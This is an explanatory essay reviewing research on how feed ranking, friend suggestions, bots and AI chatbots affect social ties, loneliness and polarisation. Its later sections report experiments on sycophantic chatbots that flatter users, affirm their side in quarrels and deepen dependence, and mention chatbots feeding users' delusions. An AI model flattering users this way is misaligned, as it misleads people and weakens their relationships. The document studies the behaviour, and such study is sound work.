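People may be more inclined to mistake a human for a bot when they disagree about politics. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people dismissed accounts with opposing views as bots. Someone who does this has a reason to stop replying or to block the account, which can end a connection between people with opposing views even when no bot is involved. The experiments did not record whom participants followed or blocked, so nobody knows how often this happens.

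People can hold the same suspicion about a whole political camp. In October 2026, the Ukrainian outlet Texty discussed an unconfirmed story that Russian bots had fallen silent after Ukrainian strikes on data centres. Its article, *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), quotes Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory. She thought the story was popular partly because it supported a comforting belief that one's political opponents are not real.

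## Feeds and friend suggestions

Recommenders affect communities by ranking posts, which changes whom people hear from, and by suggesting accounts to follow, which directly changes who is connected to whom. *WTF*, by Gupta, Goel and colleagues, describes Twitter's "Who to Follow" service, which created millions of connections a day by matching people on shared interests and common contacts.

### How a recommender multiplies or cancels an agent's effect

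Ranked feeds tend to favour posts that are already popular. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that posts in X's ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Bots that like one another's posts might therefore reach thousands of strangers, if the platform counts their likes as genuine. But a platform that detects the bots can rank their posts so low that even their followers rarely see them.

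Suggestions can spread an agent's influence too. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, studied "friend-of-friend" systems, which suggest accounts followed by the people a user already follows. They proved that in a random network, to a close approximation:

chance that a suggestion names an account = the account's followers / all ties in the network

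A bot with 5,000 followers would thus appear in friend suggestions about five times as often as one with 1,000, so buying fake followers may also get a bot suggested more often.

A bot can also change which people the system introduces to each other. Suppose two groups of four people have no ties between them. A system that suggests friends of friends would never introduce anyone in one group to anyone in the other. If a bot follows all eight people and they all follow it back, each person becomes a friend of a friend to everyone in the other group. Any ties people form through the resulting introductions will remain after the bot has gone. But if the bot's followers all belong to one large community, they gain another contact in common, and the system will introduce more of them to each other.

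### Why shared contacts can separate opinions

Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, modelled what happens when a platform prefers to suggest people with many shared contacts. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, include this rule as a special case of their own model and write it out in full. Each person who is not yet a contact gets a weight:

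weight = (shared contacts × (1 − 2 × noise) + noise) ^ strength

A candidate's chance of being suggested is their weight divided by the total weight of all candidates. Noise is a small number that gives complete strangers some chance. Strength sets how heavily shared contacts count.

Suppose Dana could meet Eli, with whom she shares four contacts, Fay, with whom she shares one, or Gus, with whom she shares none. With noise at 0.01, the chances are:

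| Strength | Eli | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | Almost 0 |

In the version by Dantas Franco and colleagues, Dana always accepts the suggestion and then drops one of her contacts at random, because her attention is limited. Most of her shared contacts are in her own circle, so the new tie is usually there too. Sometimes she drops a bridging tie, and the system rarely suggests another to replace it. The circles can drift apart this way even though nobody is trying to avoid the other side.

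After everyone has changed a tie, opinions change as well:

new opinion = 0.99 × own opinion + 0.1 × average pull of contacts

A contact's pull is tanh(0.3 × their opinion), which lies between −1 and 1, so even an extremist has limited influence. If Dana's contacts are evenly split between equally strong supporters and opponents of a policy, their pulls cancel and her opinion moves towards zero. If they all support it, she becomes a stronger supporter. On a scale from −10 to 10, a completely separate circle of supporters settles at about 9.9, and a circle of opponents at about −9.9. On a connected network with fixed ties, everyone would end up on the same side, so the division comes from the changes in ties.

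Santos and colleagues also considered people who react to opponents by shifting their opinions further away. In networks that mixed these people with others who shift their opinions closer, recommending connections between people with few shared contacts made opinions more moderate.

Dantas Franco and colleagues compared friend suggestions based on shared contacts with those based on shared opinions. Opinions polarised when either factor had enough weight. Suggestions based mainly on opinions produced two separate groups of about the same size, while those based mainly on shared contacts produced one large group and many small groups that disagreed with it. The researchers call both results fragmentation, but in their model the network loses the ties that connect its groups while the total number of ties stays the same.

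When the platform strongly favoured connecting people with similar opinions, also giving a little weight to shared contacts kept the two sides connected and made opinions less extreme. This is probably because friends of friends are less likely to agree with you than people chosen for their opinions.

Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, combined both criteria. In their simulations of 100 people with two possible opinions, people sometimes copied a contact's opinion and sometimes swapped a tie for a new one with someone who agreed with them. When they could choose anyone, frequent swapping usually split the network into two large groups. When they could choose only friends of friends, like-minded people in different parts of the network had no way to find each other, so the network broke into many small groups and left some people with no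 ties. In networks that began with high clustering, the most common group had about eight members.

### Suggestions on Twitter, Tumblr and LinkedIn

In both of these 2026 models, people give up a tie for every tie they gain. Twitter's launch of Who to Follow in the summer of 2010 gives some idea of whether real users do the same. The feature reached all users within about a week, and Su and colleagues compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after.

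| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New ties per day | 7.7 million | 9.5 million |
| New ties that closed a triangle | 72% | 75% |
| Median triangles closed by a new tie | 5 | 7 |
| New ties that the other person returned | 38% | 36% |

A tie closes a triangle when the two people already have a contact in common. The first two rows imply that such ties rose by about 1.6 million a day, and other new ties by about 0.2 million. Suggestions therefore mostly added ties within existing circles, as assumed in the models, but people did not form fewer ties outside them. It is unclear from the data whether users dropped old contacts to make room, because the data include only ties that still existed a year later. Some of the new ties would also have formed later anyway.

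Many of the gains went to celebrities. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained new ones about 50% faster than before, while those with fewer than 10,000 gained them about 15% faster. Popular accounts rarely follow people back, which probably explains the drop in returned ties. A one-way tie to a celebrity may do little to hold a community together, even if it closes a triangle.

Aiello and Barbieri (2017) studied the blogging site Tumblr in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*. They found that suggested contacts tended to be more popular, and closer to people's existing contacts, than those people found for themselves, which were far more likely to open up a new circle with no ties to the old ones. But when they matched similar users, those who had received suggestions ended up with contacts that differed more from one another's than those of users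 who had not. Each person's circle can therefore become tighter while different people's circles overlap less.

LinkedIn's experiments show that a platform can choose to create weaker ties. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analysed five years of experiments with the site's "People You May Know" feature. According to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*, LinkedIn randomly varied how many weak and strong ties it suggested, judging strength by the proportion of contacts that two people shared. The experiments covered more than 20 million people, who formed 2 billion ties and started 600,000 jobs. Weak ties helped people change jobs, but the benefit did not rise steadily as ties became weaker.

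These trials measured employment, so they do not show whether weak ties moderate opinions or connect political camps. Even two people with no shared contacts may vote the same way. LinkedIn users also have a reason to accept an introduction to a stranger, since it might lead to a job. Readers on aNobii had no such incentive and rarely accepted random suggestions.

### Changing what people see

As with bots, whether personalised feeds polarise people in a model depends largely on the modeller's assumptions about how people change their minds, according to research cited in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*.

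Academics working with Meta ran large trials on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election and published the results in 2023. One trial replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not detectably change. Another trial cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and attitudes again stayed much the same.

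Critics later argued in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's ranking to limit misinformation around the election. If so, the first trial compared a chronological feed with one that used this temporary ranking. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but the result may not apply to Facebook's usual ranked feed.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) targeted hostile posts instead of replacing the whole feed. 1,256 American volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds, so the study did not need X's cooperation. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. After three days with normal feeds, the extension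 moved flagged posts down for some people and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group.

The 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives these results after a week of changed feeds:

| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen, compared with controls | Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 |
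|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Both intervals nearly reach zero, but the two experiments had opposite effects, as one would expect if hostile posts cause dislike. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with about three years of the long-term change in how supporters of the American parties feel about each other. The final survey came the day after the trial, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were using the feed but not in that survey.

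Neither change had a detectable effect on how much people posted, replied or used X. The trial measured how people felt about the other party but not whether they followed or talked to its supporters, so warmer feelings may not have led to more contact. The same method could reduce the effect of hostile bots, because it classifies posts by their text. If it detected hostile posts from bots as often as those from people, a bot that posted only hostile content would lose about nine-tenths of its views among people using such a feed.

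### Whom people follow after X's algorithm is switched on

Ranking can also change social ties. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to its ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the trial. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

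| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01, not significant |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01, not significant |

Switching the algorithm on moved average opinion in one direction but did not make people dislike the other party more. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. The ranked feed showed more political posts, especially conservative ones, with more posts from activists and fewer from news organisations.

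Among people switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The difference is about ten people, because the researchers had follow lists for only 556 of the participants who started on the chronological feed. These new follows changed what people would see even without the algorithm. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was about 60% higher, a difference of 9 percentage points (interval 2.6 to 15.5).

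Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep following such accounts after the algorithm is switched off. This is plausible, but the trial didn't observe it, because no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off during the trial. The evidence comes from long-standing users of the ranked feed, whose follows barely changed during seven weeks without it. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from these users in ways the researchers could not measure.

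If new follows persist, they could help explain the results on Facebook and Instagram. By 2020, users had spent years with ranked feeds, and switching to a chronological feed would not have removed the accounts they had found that way. An agent that gains followers through a ranked feed could likewise keep reaching them even if the platform later stopped promoting it.

The new ties on X were follows of public accounts, not friendships. They could increase sorting if conservatives were the ones who made them, but the trial doesn't show whether the participants' existing communities became tighter or looser. The trial also tested only one platform under one owner. In 2019, Chen and colleagues tested Twitter's feed with their drifters and found no strong party bias. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* reports that Twitter amplified far-left friends' posts by 21.8% for 51 far-left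 participants, with an interval from 5.0% to 42.6%.

### Favouring posts that both sides like

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people in different camps approve of. Suppose an angry post gets 80 likes from one camp and 5 from the other, while a post about repairing a local road gets 35 from each. Ranking by total likes puts the angry post first, 85 to 70, but a bridging system that ranks by the smaller of the two counts puts the road post first, 35 to 5.

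Under this method, a bot gains reach by finding wording that both camps accept and loses it by inflaming one of them. But an operator could cheat by running bots in both camps. If 40 bots posing as members of the other camp liked the angry post, its smaller count would rise from 5 to 45, and it would return to the top. The platform therefore needs to know which accounts are people as well as which side they are on. Two camps might also both dislike a third, so a post they both approve of may still be harmful.

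Piccardi and colleagues' trial moved hostile posts down the feed without requiring that people on the other side like the posts that replaced them, so it did not test this method. The simulated feed of posts liked by political opponents came closer to testing it, but it had no human users.

### When only one person's feed changes

Piccardi et al. and Gauthier et al. assigned individuals to different feeds. This is a sound way to measure how a feed affects the person reading it, but it can miss changes that depend on many people having the same feed. If a platform gave calmer feeds to a random 1% of users, someone with 200 contacts would have about two contacts with the new feed. People who read gentler posts might write more gently, and their contacts might then do the same, but the trial would capture little of that second effect. Politicians and bot operators would also have no reason to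 rewrite their posts for 1% of readers, though they might if everyone's feed changed.

Trials of friend suggestions have another problem, because a mutual tie changes two people's networks. Suppose half of a platform's users each accept one introduction to a randomly chosen person. Those users gain 1.5 ties on average, one from their own introduction and half a tie from other people's. Users in the control group also gain half a tie on average, so the measured effect is one tie per person. If everyone accepted an introduction, each person would gain two ties on average. The LinkedIn trials took place within one network, so people in different conditions may have affected one another in this way.

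Researchers could reduce both problems by assigning whole communities to a feed or a type of suggestion. They would need many communities, and some of the effect would still spread through ties between them. An agent or recommender that creates such ties would increase this spread.

Twitter's launch of Who to Follow had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It changed suggestions for nearly everyone at once, so the results include the effects people had on one another, but no comparable group went without the feature. Four weeks may also be too short to show long-run effects. In simulations in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions could spread ties more evenly at first but much less evenly in the long run. Some effects persisted after the suggestions stopped, partly because the ties formed through them influenced which ties formed next.

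## AI companions and private chatbots

The effects of a private chatbot are harder to see than those of changes to a feed, which can show up in whom people follow. If Hana talks to a chatbot every evening, she may spend less time with her friend Ivo. If they quarrel, the chatbot may help her apologise or convince her that he should apologise. If millions of people get the same answers about politics from a chatbot, people who never meet may come to hold similar views.

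Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, point out that when someone turns to a chatbot, their relatives and friends also lose company. If two friends, Hana and Ivo, each have 80% as many free evenings because of chatbots, and they choose their evenings independently, they will meet 64% as often as before (0.8 × 0.8). A trial that changed only Hana's habits would record a fall to 80%, which understates the loss when both use chatbots.

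### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and exchange more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

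The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more had worse results on all four measures, whichever condition they were in. This is only a correlation, because participants decided how much to chat.

In the trial, the choice of voice or topic made no detectable difference over four weeks. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

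### Relief after a chat and loneliness after a month

The most favourable results come from asking people how they feel straight after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes several experiments that did this. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, one 15-minute chat with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. The paper also reports that people felt less lonely after each chat over a week, and that they underestimated how much the chatbot helped.

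This kind of relief may not make people less lonely in the long term. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants chatted with the companion app Replika over several weeks while others played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or relationships.

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested students who had just started university and were still making friends. For two weeks, 296 students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, but only the first fall was statistically significant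 (The Star, *Lonely?*, 2026). An agent that introduced new students to each other might therefore reduce their loneliness more than one that chatted with each of them.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a much larger French trial that found harm. Some participants were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, had more symptoms of depression and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

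With that many participants, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so significance alone does not mean the harm was large. The comparison group also had no daily task. Fréget told Fortune that an AI conversation may "prolong rumination", but people who wrote about their problems in a diary for 28 days might have become gloomier too. A journal group like the one in the student trial would have helped separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on personal matters.

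Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York, in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Older people who live alone may already see friends less often, so a chatbot might replace less human contact for them than for a student or a parent. Without a comparison group, though, a fall in loneliness could have other causes.

### Taking the chatbot away

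In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI, in standard deviations |
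|---|---|
| Loneliness during the trial | −0.10 (p = 0.03) |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 (p = 0.02) |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 (p = 0.02) |
| Number of people met, from daily reports | +0.15 (p = 0.007) |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 (p = 0.08) |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 (p = 0.58) |

The effect on loneliness was small. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The gap in socialising widened day by day, so a longer trial might have found a larger effect.

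Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of those who gave up AI for two weeks said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Small requests like these are one way people keep in touch, so an assistant can displace human contact even if it never acts as a friend.

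Participants in the trial knew what they were giving up and reported their own social lives, so some may have seen more people because they expected to. Everyone had agreed to abstain for $40 a week, and more than half of the people the researchers screened did not reach that stage. The results may therefore not apply to those who would find stopping hardest. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, but adjusting for this gave similar estimates.

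Even so, people saw less of one another when the French trial added AI conversations, and more of one another when Zhao and colleagues removed AI. Lonely people choosing to use chatbots can't easily explain both results, since the researchers decided whether participants used AI.

### Companion users and teenagers over a year

Trials lasting a few weeks cannot show the effects of talking to a companion for a year. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17). They also had lower well-being, and the researchers linked much of that difference to having less human company.

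Zhang and colleagues call this displacement, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether anyone's social life had shrunk. Heavy users might have been seeing few people all along. Intensive use at the start also did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, which weakens the case that intensive use simply harms people.

People who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to take the second survey, and so were those with higher well-being. The main reason people dropped out was that about 60% of the original participants had stopped using the recruitment website. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure between those who returned and those who didn't.

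404 Media reports that another year-long study, by Folk and Dunn, surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter and found that greater chatbot use went with greater loneliness. According to Hedrih (2026), the relationship seemed to run both ways, with lonely people seeking company from chatbots and then becoming lonelier. Repeated surveys can establish which came first, but something else, such as a divorce, could still cause both.

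Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary with the question asked. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 national survey which found that about three-quarters of American teenagers had used one, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, cite an estimate that 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for personal support. Trying a companion out of curiosity is evidently much more common than confiding in one. The trials described above recruited adults or university students, so they provide little evidence of how a companion affects a 14-year-old who is still learning how to make friends.

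### When a chatbot takes your side

A chatbot could also weaken a relationship by agreeing with one of the people in it. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it affirms users' views when it shouldn't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, one of which had participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again.

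The less flattering chatbot was more likely than the sycophantic one to mention the other person or how things might look to them, so a chatbot could plausibly also help people make up. The experiments measured what people said they would do, and did not track whether their friendships recovered.

Small changes in people's willingness to apologise could matter more when both people in a quarrel have a chatbot. Suppose an apology from either Hana or Ivo would end their quarrel, and each has a 50% chance of apologising. If they decide independently, they'll make up 75% of the time. If flattering chatbots reduce each person's chance of apologising to 40%, they'll make up 64% of the time.

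Ibrahim and colleagues studied how flattery affects relationships over a longer period. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no assigned chatbot. People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They had also become nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask a friend or relative, but they spent no less time with other people.

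Ibrahim and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that flattered users come to think worse of the people they are quarrelling with. In their study of another 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. This seems at odds with the finding on repairing conflicts, but the two teams measured different things and used different comparison chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot neither affirmed users nor argued the other person's case, so it may have done less to encourage an apology than the one Cheng and colleagues used.

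Even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot could also make people's political views more extreme, according to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025). The evidence on whether flattery makes people more certain of their views is less consistent. In the three-week study, which concerned personal problems, flattered users felt more certain than users whom the chatbot challenged, but no more certain than those with a neutral chatbot. Some of the apparent effect of flattery may therefore come from the lack of any challenge.

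In these experiments, researchers instructed the chatbots to flatter, so an ordinary chatbot could have weaker effects. Still, people seem to like being flattered. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

### The case that chatbots moderate opinion

Several writers argued in 2026 that mainstream chatbots bring people's views closer together. The philosopher Dan Williams made this case in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him as calling language models "a technocratising force" that gives influence back to experts after social media took it away.

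Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that two people who ask chatbots about the same event tend to get similar answers. Companies train the models on similar text, and each model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it instructions or context. Even Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company, contradicted conservatives who asked it about a fatal shooting by an immigration agent.

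Matthews compares chatbots to American television news in the 1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. He does not think that a consensus formed this way is always right. In 1961 the head of CBS fired a reporter for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. Chatbots could likewise lead people to agree on something wrong.

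*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Burn-Murdoch, 2026), a Financial Times article, provides the main evidence. Burn-Murdoch had the most widely used chatbots discuss politics with simulated users and found that all of them nudged the users away from the most extreme positions. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, describes the method. The discussions covered 61 topics from a large American election survey. Half the simulated users had no stated politics, and half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans. Users were matched to chatbots using polling on which ones each party's supporters prefer. Grok nudged users to the right and GPT to the left, but hardline partisans on both sides became less extreme on average, even when the chatbot had information about their politics.

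The article drew quick replies. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel wrote that they wanted the claim to be true, but concluded from years of research on polarisation that it wasn't. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) pointed to reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots appear to feed users' delusions.

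The most serious problem is that all the users in the test were simulated. Language models tend to drift towards agreement, so simulated users may be easier to persuade than people. Movement away from extremes can also appear by chance. Someone at the very end of a scale can only move inwards, so if answers vary at random between conversations, the most extreme users will look more moderate afterwards.

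Experiments with real people give the claim less support. *DeliberationBench* found no evidence that private chatbot conversations narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and in Kalla's eight-week experiment, chatbots that quietly argued against users' views barely changed those views. These results also count against the opposite fear, that a few weeks of using an ordinary chatbot will turn people into extremists.

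### One chatbot for everyone or one for each side

Matthews admits that sycophancy gives him the most pause. He suspects that it leads to delusions in only a minority of users, after long conversations, and that the threat of lawsuits is pushing companies to reduce it. His argument depends on people giving chatbots little context when they ask questions. But chatbots increasingly remember earlier conversations, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation may increase sycophancy.

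The averaging rule used in models of opinion shows why this matters. Suppose two political camps have average opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and everyone moves a fraction θ of the way towards the position of their chatbot. Then:

new gap between camps = (1 − θ) × old gap + θ × gap between their chatbots

The table shows the result when θ is 0.25.

| Chatbots | Positions | Camps afterwards | Gap (0.60 before) |
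|---|---|---|---|
| One shared, in the centre | 0.5 | 0.275 and 0.725 | 0.45 |
| One shared, leaning to one side | 0.7 | 0.325 and 0.775 | 0.45 |
| One for each camp, both moderate | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.50 |
| One for each camp, agreeing with it | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.60 |
| One for each camp, more extreme than it | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.175 and 0.825 | 0.65 |

A shared chatbot narrows the gap between its users even if it is biased, although the bias shifts everyone in one direction. Separate chatbots widen the gap only if their positions are further apart than their users' positions. Burn-Murdoch's results resemble the third row, where the chatbot each side prefers leans towards that side but is less extreme than its users. Flattery that only repeats a user's opinion belongs in the fourth row. Under this rule, a chatbot has to go further than its users to polarise them, for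 instance by supplying new arguments for what they already believe.

A chatbot that always agrees is also likely to make people discuss things less with each other, which the rule leaves out. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had just talked through a problem with a sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel they had discussed it enough, and expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand. If this applies to politics too, a person who takes an opinion to an agreeable chatbot may never raise it with a friend who would have disagreed. The two friends would then stop influencing each other, even though neither had become more extreme.

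### Fewer conversations or fewer friends

The studies mostly measured how much contact people had, which can fall while a friendship survives. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the registration for the French trial, defines objective loneliness in terms of real-life interactions. Zhao and colleagues asked participants each day how many people they had interacted with, so someone who reported five people on Monday and five on Tuesday might have met the same five twice or ten different people.

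Zhao and colleagues came closest to counting friends. They measured social support with the short Lubben Social Network Scale, which asks roughly how many relatives and friends a person hears from, can confide in and can call on for help. Scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations among those who gave up AI for two weeks. In so short a time, people more likely felt closer to the friends they had than gained new ones. None of these trials or surveys appears to have listed participants' friends by name and checked later which ties remained, or asked the friends themselves.

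There is fairly good evidence that using AI can slightly reduce how much people see one another over a few weeks, but no direct evidence that it ends friendships. This withdrawal is also not the same as political polarisation. If people cut back equally on time with friends who share their politics and friends who don't, they see less of each other without their community becoming more divided. The trials that changed how often people met did not test whether participants' politics had changed. AI flattery made political views more extreme in a single conversation, but it did not reduce time with other people over three weeks.

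Chatbots may reduce contact with acquaintances more than with close friends. Close friends have many reasons to talk, but someone may contact a colleague in another department only for help with a spreadsheet, which an AI assistant can give instead. Acquaintances like these often provide the bridging ties between communities. The trials did not record which people participants saw less often, so whether bridging ties weaken first remains a guess.
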